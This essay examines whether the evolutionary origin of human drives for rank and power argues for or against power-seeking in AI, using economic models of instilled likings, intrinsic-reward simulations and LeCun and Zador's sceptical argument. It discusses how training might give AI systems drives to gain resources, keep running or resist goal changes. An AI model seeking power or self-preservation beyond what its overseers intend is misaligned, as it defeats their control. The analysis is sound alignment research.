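# Does the evolutionary origin of human power drives count for or against power-seeking in AI?

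## What does it mean to say that evolution turned useful strategies into drives?

An AI system seeks power when it gains resources, access or influence, or keeps itself running, beyond what the people responsible for it intended. Part of the debate over how likely this is rests on a comparison with humans. Many people want rank, money and influence over others. A common evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who gained rank and resources left more descendants, who inherited a liking for both. Researchers who accept this explanation disagree about what it implies for AI. Some infer that machines, which have no such ancestors, will have no such liking. Others reply that the methods used to train AI systems resemble natural selection in the respect that matters and could have the same result.

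### Means, ends and drives

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a further goal. For example, someone who takes the bus only to get to the dentist would stop taking it if the dentist moved in next door. To tell which kind a goal is, one can remove any further goal it serves, or make it useless for that further goal, and see whether the agent still pursues it.

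Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, influence or continued operation. People can want it as a means to something else or for its own sake. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a 1938 passage in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguishes a politician who enters public life to get certain measures enacted from one who wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

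A drive, such as hunger, is a standing tendency to want something without having to reason out what it is good for. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander points out that evolution instilled hunger in him, not the behaviour of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which he worked out for himself. So a drive can leave most of the method to learning and planning, and a creature can still be very clever about satisfying it.

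A drive for power is a desire for power that needs no further reason at the time. In reasoned power-seeking, an agent pursues power because it has worked out that power serves its current goal. The two may look identical from outside for years, but if power stops being useful, only the agent with the drive will still want it.

We will say that selection or training "compiles" a strategy when it turns the strategy into a drive that no longer refers to the end the strategy served. Similarly, a programmer's compiler turns readable source code into instructions that a machine runs directly, without using the source again.

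### Why a trait exists and what its bearer wants

The standard statement of the evolutionary part of this idea comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), in which the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a problem affecting reproduction. Fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its inherited design, either through its own offspring or through relatives who share that design.

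Tooby and Cosmides start from random changes in inherited designs. Most of these changes do harm, but a few happen to make the design reproduce more, and those spread until the whole species has them. This process took place over past generations, and it does not adjust a particular person's behaviour to suit her reproductive prospects. Her behaviour comes from the mechanisms she inherited and the input they receive from her surroundings. Some of those mechanisms involve goals, but the goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides think that none of the mechanisms has maximising fitness as its goal. They add that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system, but that is a much stronger claim, and the account of drives doesn't depend on it.

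Their example of the wrong question is how Susan increases her fitness by salting her eggs. The better question is what mechanism, if any, shapes humans' preference for salt, and how it suited people's need for salt and their chances of finding it in the Pleistocene.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that the explanation of a trait lies entirely in the past. A mechanism exists because of what it did for ancestors, and whether it still benefits its bearer depends on how closely present conditions resemble the old ones. They say people wrongly move from "evolution maximises fitness" to "organisms try to maximise fitness" because evolution works by feedback, which looks like goal-seeking.

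Not every biologist describes behaviour this way. The same paper opens with a quotation from Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of social strategies within a species might all follow from a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. One could also object that the two descriptions answer different questions, since fitness explains why the mechanism exists and the mechanism explains how the behaviour comes about. That seems right, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves allow that treating organisms as fitness-maximisers can be a useful heuristic. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions once conditions change. A creature that calculated its fitness would revise its behaviour when the old strategy stopped increasing that fitness, whereas an adaptation-executer would keep using it.

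### The taste for sugar and fat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took up the phrase in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, and explained it using food as an example. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, and sugar and fat were the richest sources. Ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children, and after enough generations everyone carried the genes for liking sugar.

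Those genes build fairly simple mechanisms. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes people want more food like what they just ate. It doesn't represent reproduction or famine. It didn't need to, because our ancestors' desire for sweet things reliably led them to get calories, which reliably helped them have children.

Newborns provide some evidence that liking sweetness doesn't require reasoning, since they are too young to understand energy balance. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reviews research that found that most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness. Researchers can see the preference in infants' faces and in how they suck.

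The food available to people has since changed. A scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found, and our taste buds still respond as theirs did. The same twin study reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom keep to the recommended intake of free sugars. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* similarly reports that the appetite for fat was an advantage when nutritious food was scarce and now predisposes people to eat too much of it. Yudkowsky argues that these tastes persist even though overeating may even reduce a person's chances of reproducing, when the tastes evolved because they improved those chances.

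*Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that a mismatch with ancestral scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. That is a fair point, but it concerns how much people eat. The case here depends only on the smaller claim that people like sweet things without needing a reason to.

Knowing why a drive evolved does not remove it. Alexander uses sex as an example. He knows that the sex drive spread because it led to children, but knowing this does not turn it into a wish for as many children as possible. He does want some children, but because he likes them, and he has no urge to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

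### Rank and resources

The same account applies to rank and resources, though the evidence is weaker. If ancestors who rose in their group, or controlled more food and land, had more surviving children, then any inherited tendency to enjoy gaining rank or controlling resources would have spread. People with that tendency would want rank the way they want sugar, without thinking about descendants.

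High rank seems to help men reproduce among the Tsimane, an Amazonian people in Bolivia who live largely by foraging and farming. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of long-running fieldwork, distinguishes dominance, the ability to win physical confrontations, from prestige, the respect and influence that come from skill or character. Men with more of either tend to have higher marital fertility for their age and more extramarital affairs. Men with more prestige also tend to lose fewer children. These are correlations in one living society, so they illustrate the kind of reproductive advantage that selection would have needed to produce a drive for rank, but they cannot establish that it did.

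The largest review of whether the drive exists, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), concludes that the desire for status is fundamental, while acknowledging that several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out. The review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. It separates status from power, which it defines as influence through control of resources or the capacity to punish, and it excludes studies of dominance. Its evidence that people crave respect is therefore not automatically evidence that they crave control. The review also suggests that, regardless of evolution, people might acquire the desire for status within a lifetime because societies today reward high status so richly.

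A desire for power itself is hard to isolate because power nearly always brings other benefits. Gomez-Martinez and Herz designed a clever experiment to try to do this. Each participant first chose repeatedly between ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the researchers found two divisions she had no preference between. She could then pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or let someone else choose. Neither division gave her any money, she did not care which one the strangers got, and the choice was private, so it earned her no prestige. Paying to choose therefore suggests that she valued making the decision itself.

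Researchers disagree about how much humans want power for its own sake. Of the 1,514 people whose willingness to pay for power Gomez-Martinez and Herz could test, 41.4% paid to keep it, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% paid to be rid of it. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, found only weak evidence that people want power for its own sake, and concluded that most people hold on to decisions because they dislike interference. Both sides of the argument about AI assume that some humans do want power for its own sake.

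### How training shapes an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together determine the output for a given input. Gradient training adjusts these parameters in small steps to improve the network's score on some measure. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would raise the score, and how steeply. The program then adjusts all the parameters at once and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

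What counts as the score depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, which comes first, a language model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and is changed to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A game-playing program might receive a point for each win, and a model that writes software might receive one when its code passes the tests.

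Training produces a policy, a rule stored in the system's parameters that maps what the system observes to what it does. The reward signal is part of the training process, so it stops when training ends, and after that only the policy runs.

Tooby and Cosmides's distinction has a parallel in AI training. Reproduction explains why humans have the mechanisms they have, but humans do not generally try to reproduce as much as possible. Similarly, reward explains why a policy turned out as it did, but that does not mean the policy aims at reward. It might aim at something that regularly accompanied reward in training, or at nothing that should be called a goal. Alexander says both evolution and gradient descent can train instincts as well as planning, but how gradient training might turn a strategy into a goal needs a separate explanation.

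### Two readings of the same premise

Call the sceptical argument the evolution-only reading. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador are its best-known defenders. Spelled out in full, it runs:

1. Humans have drives for power because natural selection compiled the strategies of gaining rank and resources into drives.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
3. Nothing else in the making of an AI system produces a drive for power.
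4. So AI systems will have no drive for power.
5. A system with no drive for power does not seek power.
6. So AI systems will not seek power.

The argument needs lines 3 and 5, which are easy to leave unstated. Birds fly because selection gave them wings, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Line 5 also rules out power-seeking that comes from reasoning, which by definition needs no drive.

The opposing argument, the training reading, begins from the same place:

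1. Humans have drives for power because natural selection compiled the strategies of gaining rank and resources into drives.
2. Gradient training also compiles means into goals: strategies that raise the score become things the system pursues for their own sake.
3. Gaining power is among the means that pay in training.
4. So training gives AI systems a drive for power.
5. That drive persists outside training.
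6. So trained AI systems will seek power in use, even where it serves no goal that anyone gave them.

A careful defender would replace "will" with "may" and refer to some systems rather than all. Even then, the training reading depends on three claims, in lines 2, 3 and 5, and any one of them could be false while the other two are true.

Suppose training does turn useful means into goals, but the tasks are short mathematics problems. The system might develop a drive to check its work, but it would have no reason to develop one for power, because power never helped. Now suppose power does help, as in a strategy game where the player with the most territory usually wins, but the system works out afresh each time whether territory is worth having. It would stop collecting territory as soon as collecting stopped helping, because it has no drive for territory itself. Or suppose training does create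 a drive for territory, but only the look of that game triggers it, or a later round of training removes it. Then the drive would have formed but would not affect what the system does once deployed.

All three claims hold for sugar. Selection turned the eating of rich food into a liking for it, rich food helped our ancestors reproduce, and the liking persisted after supermarkets arrived. For a trained system, each claim has to be shown separately, and doubt about any of them lowers the probability that all three hold. For illustration, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that training turns useful strategies into drives, 0.7 to the claim that seeking power is useful in training if the first claim holds, and 0.7 to the claim that the drive persists in new conditions if the first two hold. The probability of all three together is then about 0.34. Later sections test these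 claims, along with the unstated premises of the evolution-only reading.

Line 1 adds little to the logic of either argument. In the training reading, the conclusion follows without it, but it makes line 2 believable by giving one case in which a blind process of improvement turned means into ends. In the evolution-only reading, it makes line 3 believable by suggesting that drives for power have a special source.

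Showing that one reading is false also doesn't show that the other is true. If training never rewarded power, an AI system could not acquire a drive for it through reward. But the evolution-only reading is true only if an AI system could not acquire the drive in any other way, including by imitating the people who wrote the training text or through deliberate design by a developer who wants an ambitious machine.

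## Why would selection build in a desire for the means and not only for the end?

Humans can plan, so selection could in principle have produced people who wanted only descendants, and who ate, rested or sought rank whenever they worked out that it would help them have more. Such people would not overeat ice cream. We need to explain why selection produced adaptation-executers instead.

If selection built a desire for power itself into humans because of an accident of human biology, the human case gives us little reason to expect that desire anywhere else, including in AI. If building it in is advantageous under general conditions, we can look for those conditions in other processes that select among agents.

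### What a person can see and what her ancestors' lives reveal

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary economics paper, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people care about food for its own sake when a rational creature could treat it purely as a means to offspring. People plainly care about things other than offspring. Birth rates fell as modern incomes rose, and many people have fewer children than they could so that they can consume more of other things.

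Rayo and Robson answer that two kinds of information bear on a decision, and the person has only one of them. Some facts, which they call s, stay the same over evolutionary time. For example, fatty food supplies energy, and sunlight helps the body make vitamin D. These facts affected whether our ancestors survived, so inherited likings can reflect them even though no single person could easily check them. Other facts, which they call t, are local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. The person can see these, but they change too fast for inherited likings to reflect them.

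The model represents the trial and error of natural selection as a designer called "Nature". A person's number of surviving children, y, depends on her act, x, and on the true state of the world, σ. Nature knows one clue to σ, s, and chooses what the person will care about. The person then acts on another clue, t.

Rayo and Robson then work through four scenarios, one for each combination of whether the person knows s and whether her likings can vary with t.

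In two of the scenarios, she knows both s and t. She then needs to want only offspring, whether or not her likings can vary, because she has all the information and can work out the rest. Rayo and Robson don't think humans are like this. People are not born knowing that the match between their own immune system and a partner's affects their children's health, and they couldn't inspect the match even if they knew. But partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to them.

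In another scenario she doesn't know s, but her likings can vary with every local detail. The designer could then attach pleasure only to the right act in each possible situation, and she would be an automaton with no need to think. Human likings do vary a little in this way. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant when we are hot. But a complete list of situations would be immense, and Rayo and Robson speculate that an animal able to draw inferences needs fewer resources than one with such a list.

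That leaves the scenario they consider closest to human life, in which she doesn't know s and her likings don't vary with t. If she wants only offspring here, she acts on local facts alone and wastes everything her ancestors' lives could have told her. Rayo and Robson prove that this is almost never the best design. Their Theorem 1 says that the following utility function, meaning the quantity she tries to make as large as possible, leads her to exactly the act she would choose if she knew both s and t:

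U = y + α(x, s)

She cares about offspring, y, and has a liking, α, for the act itself. The liking depends on the stable facts and on how much of the act she does. For each amount of the act, some local facts would make that amount right. Someone who saw only those local facts would misjudge the value of doing slightly more, and the liking at that amount is set to correct exactly that error. The proof assumes that extra units of the act bring diminishing returns, that a better state of the world makes more of the act worthwhile, and that higher values of s and t both point to a better state.

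### An example with numbers

The numbers here are invented, but the set-up resembles Rayo and Robson's example about work and leisure. Suppose a woman digs up x baskets of a wild root. Each basket adds σ to her reproductive success, and the effort of digging subtracts x²/2, so her fitness is σx − x²/2. Her expected fitness is highest when x equals the expected value of σ.

Let σ be the sum of s, t and random noise that averages zero. The stable part, s = 2, is a slow health benefit that she can't perceive. The local part, t = 1, is the quality of this year's crop, which she can see. She knows nothing about s and assumes it averages 0.

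She estimates σ at 1, so if she cares only about offspring, she digs one basket. The true expected value is 3, so her expected fitness is 3 × 1 − 1/2 = 2.5. If she also has a liking for digging roots worth 2x, the amount given by the formula in Theorem 1, she maximises x − x²/2 + 2x and digs three baskets. Her expected fitness is then 3 × 3 − 9/2 = 4.5, the highest possible. The table also shows what happens if she knows s, and if s falls to 0 while her liking stays the same.

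| Stable benefit s | Does she know s? | What she cares about | Baskets | Expected fitness | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | offspring only | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | no | offspring and digging | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | yes | offspring only | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | yes | offspring and digging | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | no | offspring only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | no | offspring and digging | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

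Someone who knows s doesn't need the liking and is worse off with it, because she counts the same benefit twice. Once the stable benefit disappears, the liking harms her because she goes on digging three baskets when she would do better to stay at home, with a fitness of 0.

The liking is also a final goal by the test of making the means useless. Suppose she learns for certain that the root is now worthless, so that σ is 0. She will still dig two baskets because she likes digging, since 2x − x²/2 is largest at x = 2, and she will lose two units of fitness.

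A liking for digging works better than a fixed habit of digging three baskets because the crop varies. In a very good year, with t = 4, the woman with the liking digs six baskets and gets 18, while one with the fixed habit gets 13.5. A liking builds the stable information into the goal and leaves the person free to use local information, such as how good the year is.

### How strong should the liking be?

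In a second version of Rayo and Robson's model, the two sources of information can differ in precision. If λ is the inherited source's share of the total precision, the liking for the act gets a weight of λ/(1 − λ) relative to offspring. This weight is 1 when each source supplies half the precision and 9 when the inherited source supplies nine-tenths. As the person's own information becomes worthless by comparison, concern for offspring disappears and only the liking for the act remains.

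They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because there are so many to cross, but hikers worry more about polar bears. An instinctive fear of large carnivores works well because there is almost never a good reason to walk up to one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes more sense to rely on their judgement in that case.

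The person in this model usually still wants offspring, alongside other things. That is a milder conclusion than Tooby and Cosmides's view that no human mechanism has fitness as its goal, but I don't think the difference matters much. Rayo and Robson point out that one can rewrite the same utility function without mentioning offspring, since y itself depends on the act and the state of the world. And for the argument about power, it is enough that the person also wants the means for its own sake.

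### Why can't people find out for themselves?

All of this assumes that the woman can't discover s during her own life. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain that people have too few children to learn it from experience. In their example, a person chooses between option A, which leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B, which has the odds reversed. She tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin if they tie. She ends up with the worse option a third of the time, whereas someone born with a preference for A always chooses the better one.

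People born preferring A have an average of 5/3 offspring after the choice, compared with 14/9 for those who experiment. At these rates, the first group roughly doubles in size relative to the second in ten generations.

Eating gives much faster feedback than having children. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) studied a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, as a gambler does with slot machines. He showed that individuals whose utility tracks the expected number of offspring from each outcome can adapt quickly to whatever odds they meet, using a rule of thumb without any beliefs about probabilities. For example, they can learn which hillside has the most fruit because each meal is a reward. If only births counted as rewards, they would die before collecting enough data.

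Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that supplying the missing knowledge directly would be vastly harder for selection than adjusting desires. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the reason. Building a brain that knows about vitamin A, how it affects each organ, and how the organs affect reproduction would take an enormous number of coordinated changes. They estimate that a fairly complete basic grammar, which humans do seem to have some inborn grasp of, would fit in a couple of dozen pages, whereas even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition fills thousands.

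### A liking corrects a mistake

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person can accept or reject an option, such as eating a piece of meat. Each choice has some chance of success, and she judges the two chances from imperfect signals. If she always interprets those signals correctly, the best design is for her to care only about success. Otherwise, it is generally better for her to also like or dislike the act itself, by an amount that makes her switch to accepting at the point where accepting becomes the better choice.

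In one of their examples, an agent chooses between accepting and rejecting. Accepting succeeds with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1, each value equally likely, and she observes it perfectly. Rejecting always succeeds with probability 1/3, but her signal about it is pure noise between 0 and 1. So when the two look equally good to her, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best correction is a liking for accepting that counts as much as an extra 1/3 chance of success. Their figures imply that this raises her overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%, and that she would reach about 55.6% if she knew rejecting was worth 1/3. The liking therefore makes up for only part of her ignorance here, unlike in Rayo and Robson's theorem.

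The strength of a drive therefore reflects how badly people would have misjudged the means without the drive when the decision was close, and needn't reflect how valuable the means was. Samuelson and Swinkels say people don't need to like courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it.

This complicates the usual evolutionary story about rank, because the usefulness of rank is not enough by itself to establish a drive for it. If our ancestors already liked food, sex and safety, and could see that high-ranking people got more of all three, they would have sought rank by reasoning, and a separate drive would have added little. Selection should produce a drive for rank only to the extent that rank brought benefits people overlooked or undervalued. There may well have been such benefits. Among the Tsimane, for instance, men with more prestige lose fewer children, a pattern that a man with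 a handful of children could hardly detect from his own life.

Rayo and Robson also sketch why people might care about how they compare with others. A neighbour's choices reflect what the neighbour has seen, so it can be useful to like doing what the neighbours do. I find this more convincing as an explanation of imitation than of wanting to be on top.

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that mistakes also matter more when people don't survive to correct them. Most people fear snakes and hardly anyone fears mushrooms, though both can kill. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and the rest see no sign of danger. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will have no reason to stop crossing it before a snake kills her. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand of the people who eat it and makes all the others ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but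 nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. So we should expect built-in fears mainly of dangers that people can't safely discover for themselves, and those fears should persist even when people are told they are safe.

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that taking those ideas seriously leads to a different picture of human behaviour. These models are arguments about what would have been advantageous, not evidence of what happened. Rayo and Robson similarly concede that other designs could have led to equally good choices, and that humans may have this one through historical accident. But the models do establish that a creature can be rational, in the sense of making the best use of its information, and still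 do better with a built-in liking for the means.

### Thirst without any payoff for drinking

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested the idea by simulation. In most reinforcement learning, the reward is the designer's measure of success. Singh and colleagues separated the two by fixing a measure of fitness, then searching for the reward that would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness by the end of its life.

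The agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers divided into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners varied between lives. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. The agent was always hungry except just after eating, and its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking itself added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

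The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method. It kept a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. So the reward worked as this agent's goal, which we can't assume about every system trained with reinforcement learning.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave these rewards:

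| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It shows a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent kept drinking and seldom ate.

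The agent still had to learn where the food and water were in its particular world. This matches the division Rayo and Robson describe. The need for water was constant across lives and ended up in the reward, while the water's location varied and the agent learned it.

The result was arguably half built in, because the search was limited to rewards based on hunger and thirst. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, partly addressed this by letting the reward also depend on the agent's position. He also replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small computer programs. In early results, the evolved rewards beat both the fitness-based reward and the best one from 2009. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little.

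### Opening empty boxes

In the second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the means was further removed from the end. The grid now had two boxes in different corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, and only eating counted towards fitness.

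In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that half. The best reward function still favored opening boxes, giving a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to run between the boxes and open them, so they were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Agents with only the fitness-based reward had to start learning then that boxes contained food.

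An observer who saw only the first half of such a life would think opening boxes was pointless. The agent had no plan to eat later and no information that food was coming. The search had favoured a reward for opening boxes because, in every life, boxes eventually helped the agent get food.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same experiments, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare this with exploration and play in animals. Animals also learn to like new things during their lives, such as something that repeatedly comes before food, but these likings fade unless the pairing is renewed. The appeal of exploring does not, and children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it is useful. Singh and colleagues conclude that selection built in the liking for exploration.

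### Limited agents

The agents in the models so far lacked information. But an agent can have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied this case in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by varying how far ahead an agent could plan.

The agent was a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The bird could see the worm from anywhere, but if it could plan only three steps ahead and the worm was five steps away, it saw no benefit in any move and wandered at random.

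Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This made it explore systematically until the worm came within its planning range. At some planning depths, the extra reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. It helped birds of middling planning ability most. A bird that couldn't plan at all behaved randomly under any reward. This world never required planning more than eight steps ahead, so a bird that could plan that far could already take the best route to every worm and gained nothing from the extra reward.

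In another test the bird planned without any limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. It also had a poor memory: its model of the world took no account of which corridors it had already checked. The results, as worms eaten per thousand steps, were these:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Also rewarded for novelty | 74.5 |
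| Keeping full track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird that cared only about worms did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh and colleagues explain that its faulty model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. Pursuing only the true goal can be close to the worst policy for a creature with a bad model of the world.

A liking can also be useful outside the world that produced it. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room whose two squares looked identical to the agent. An agent rewarded only for eating kept walking in and out of the same door, expecting to come out on the other side. The best added reward included a penalty for being in places the agent predicted badly, and it sent the agent round the long way. They then used the same reward in a different grid, where a giant fan blew the agent back. With this reward, the agent ate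 78.2 worms per thousand steps, close to the 80.6 with a reward designed for the fan and well above the 33.5 with a reward only for eating. The two grids had different obstacles, but avoiding places it couldn't predict helped the agent in both.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from goals of its own, and that the benefit shrinks as agents become less limited. They don't prove this, and the worlds they study are tiny. But the bird that plans eight steps ahead and the woman who already knows s both fit the conjecture.

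### When compiling pays

Three conditions make it worthwhile to turn a useful strategy into a drive:

1. The selecting process carries information that the agent lacks and can't cheaply obtain.
2. The agent's computation is limited, so it can't work out what the means is worth even from information it has.
3. The link from the means to the end is stable across the lives, or the rounds of training, in which selection takes place.

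Either of the first two conditions is enough to make a drive useful. The bird with the short planning range could see everything, and the woman digging roots could calculate perfectly, yet a drive would help each of them. But selection can build in a drive only if the link between means and end is stable. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast famine with the movements of game animals. Famine remained a threat throughout human evolution, even after long runs of good years, so a liking for eating whenever food was at hand made sense. Herds changed their routes too often for an inherited preference about where to hunt to be useful.

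These conditions concern what is advantageous during selection, and they don't require the link between the means and the end to last afterwards. They also don't depend on genes or reproduction, so we can ask whether any selection process, including gradient training, meets them.

Human wants suggest which means selection makes us desire for their own sake. Rayo and Robson give money as the clearest example of something people want only as a means, and they cite a list of things people want for their own sake that includes prestige. Money is a recent invention, and anyone can see what it buys. People have lived for far longer in groups where respect brings help, and much of that help comes years later or goes to their children, so it is hard to trace back to the respect that brought it.

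## Does the evolutionary origin of human power drives show that AI will lack them?

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and Zador argue that human power drives come only from evolution, so an intelligent machine wouldn't want to take over the world.

LeCun and Zador trace the fear of power-seeking AI to human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them dominate one another and so reproduce. Intelligence and dominance went together for so long that people now assume one brings the other. But LeCun and Zador define intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight.

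They argue that in living things the goals came from natural selection, which wired survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. The survival instinct then leads to an impulse to dominate others. AI systems never went through selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". A machine's intelligence is therefore not tied to survival and can serve whatever goals people set for it.

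On a charitable reading, this argument is about the burden of proof. Nobody expects a calculator to enjoy long division, because nothing in how it was made would produce enjoyment. Power is one of a vast number of things a machine could want, and the creatures known to want it got that desire from evolution, which no machine went through. Anyone who expects a machine to want power should therefore be able to name what would produce the desire.

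However, showing that AI systems did not need a drive for power does not prove that they lack one. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve the goal of gaining power as easily as the goal of forecasting the weather. Separating intelligence from goals therefore removes only one reason to expect a drive for power.

The fact that AI systems did not evolve is good evidence that they lack a drive for power only if nothing else in their history was likely to produce one. Similarly, because smoking causes most lung cancer, a doctor will think the disease unlikely in a patient who has never smoked, but she will be much less confident if he worked with asbestos for thirty years.

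### Elephants, orangutans and women

LeCun and Zador suggest that people would be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. They describe the following differences between the sexes:

| Animal | Did natural selection shape it? | What dominance brings, on their account | Does it seek dominance? |
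|---|---|---|---|
| Female Asian elephants | yes | nothing mentioned | no clear hierarchy |
| Male elephants | yes | mating with receptive females | frequently |
| Female orangutans | yes | nothing mentioned | no |
| Male orangutans | yes | access to females | occasionally |

They conclude that seeking dominance is associated with testosterone more than with intelligence. They add that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

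These cases show that intelligence is not enough to produce a drive for dominance. Female elephants are clever and live together without clear ranks, so we shouldn't expect a machine to want to rule just because it is clever. But the argument that AI will lack this drive also requires that the drive cannot arise without natural selection. No animal can be evidence for that, because every animal, including those in the table, was shaped by natural selection. Testing it would require something intelligent that did not evolve, and the obvious candidates are the AI systems under debate.

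The difference between male and female elephants suggests another explanation. Selection shaped both sexes, but on LeCun and Zador's account, only the strongest males get to mate. Selection seems to have produced the drive only where dominance helped animals reproduce. Testosterone may be part of how the drive works in male mammals, but it doesn't explain why they have it. A machine without hormones can't have the drive in that form, but it might have been trained in a way that rewarded gaining power.

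The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same comparison with humans. He writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and he gives women as an example of a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes him in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, a March 2026 essay.

Women are as much a product of natural selection as men are, so if they lack the urge to conquer, that is because selection didn't produce it in them. Pinker's example, like the elephants, therefore suggests that whether such an urge develops depends on what a process rewards. Pinker appears to accept something close to this. According to Boudry, he concedes that the situation would be different if people made superintelligent AI systems compete in an unsupervised Darwinian tournament.

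Conquest is also only one kind of power. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. An AI system could likewise want to keep running or keep its resources without wanting to dominate anyone.

### Can anything other than evolution produce a drive?

A designer could build such a drive into an AI, and LeCun has described how. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his plan for a machine with an "intrinsic cost" module. This module scores the machine's situation, and the machine acts to keep the cost low over the long run. LeCun writes that "basic drives can be hard-wired in this module", including feeling good when influencing the state of the world and when having a full energy supply.

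A machine that likes influencing the world, whatever the purpose, comes close to having a drive for power. LeCun's list also includes gentler drives, such as feeling good when people nearby are happy, and he presumably expects these to keep the machine's behaviour acceptable. But if a machine can have any of the drives on his list, he can't also hold that drives come only from evolution.

A computer search can also produce a desire for a means, as it did with thirst in simulations by Singh and colleagues. Thirst in a grid world is very different from ambition, but no designer decided in advance that thirst should be unpleasant.

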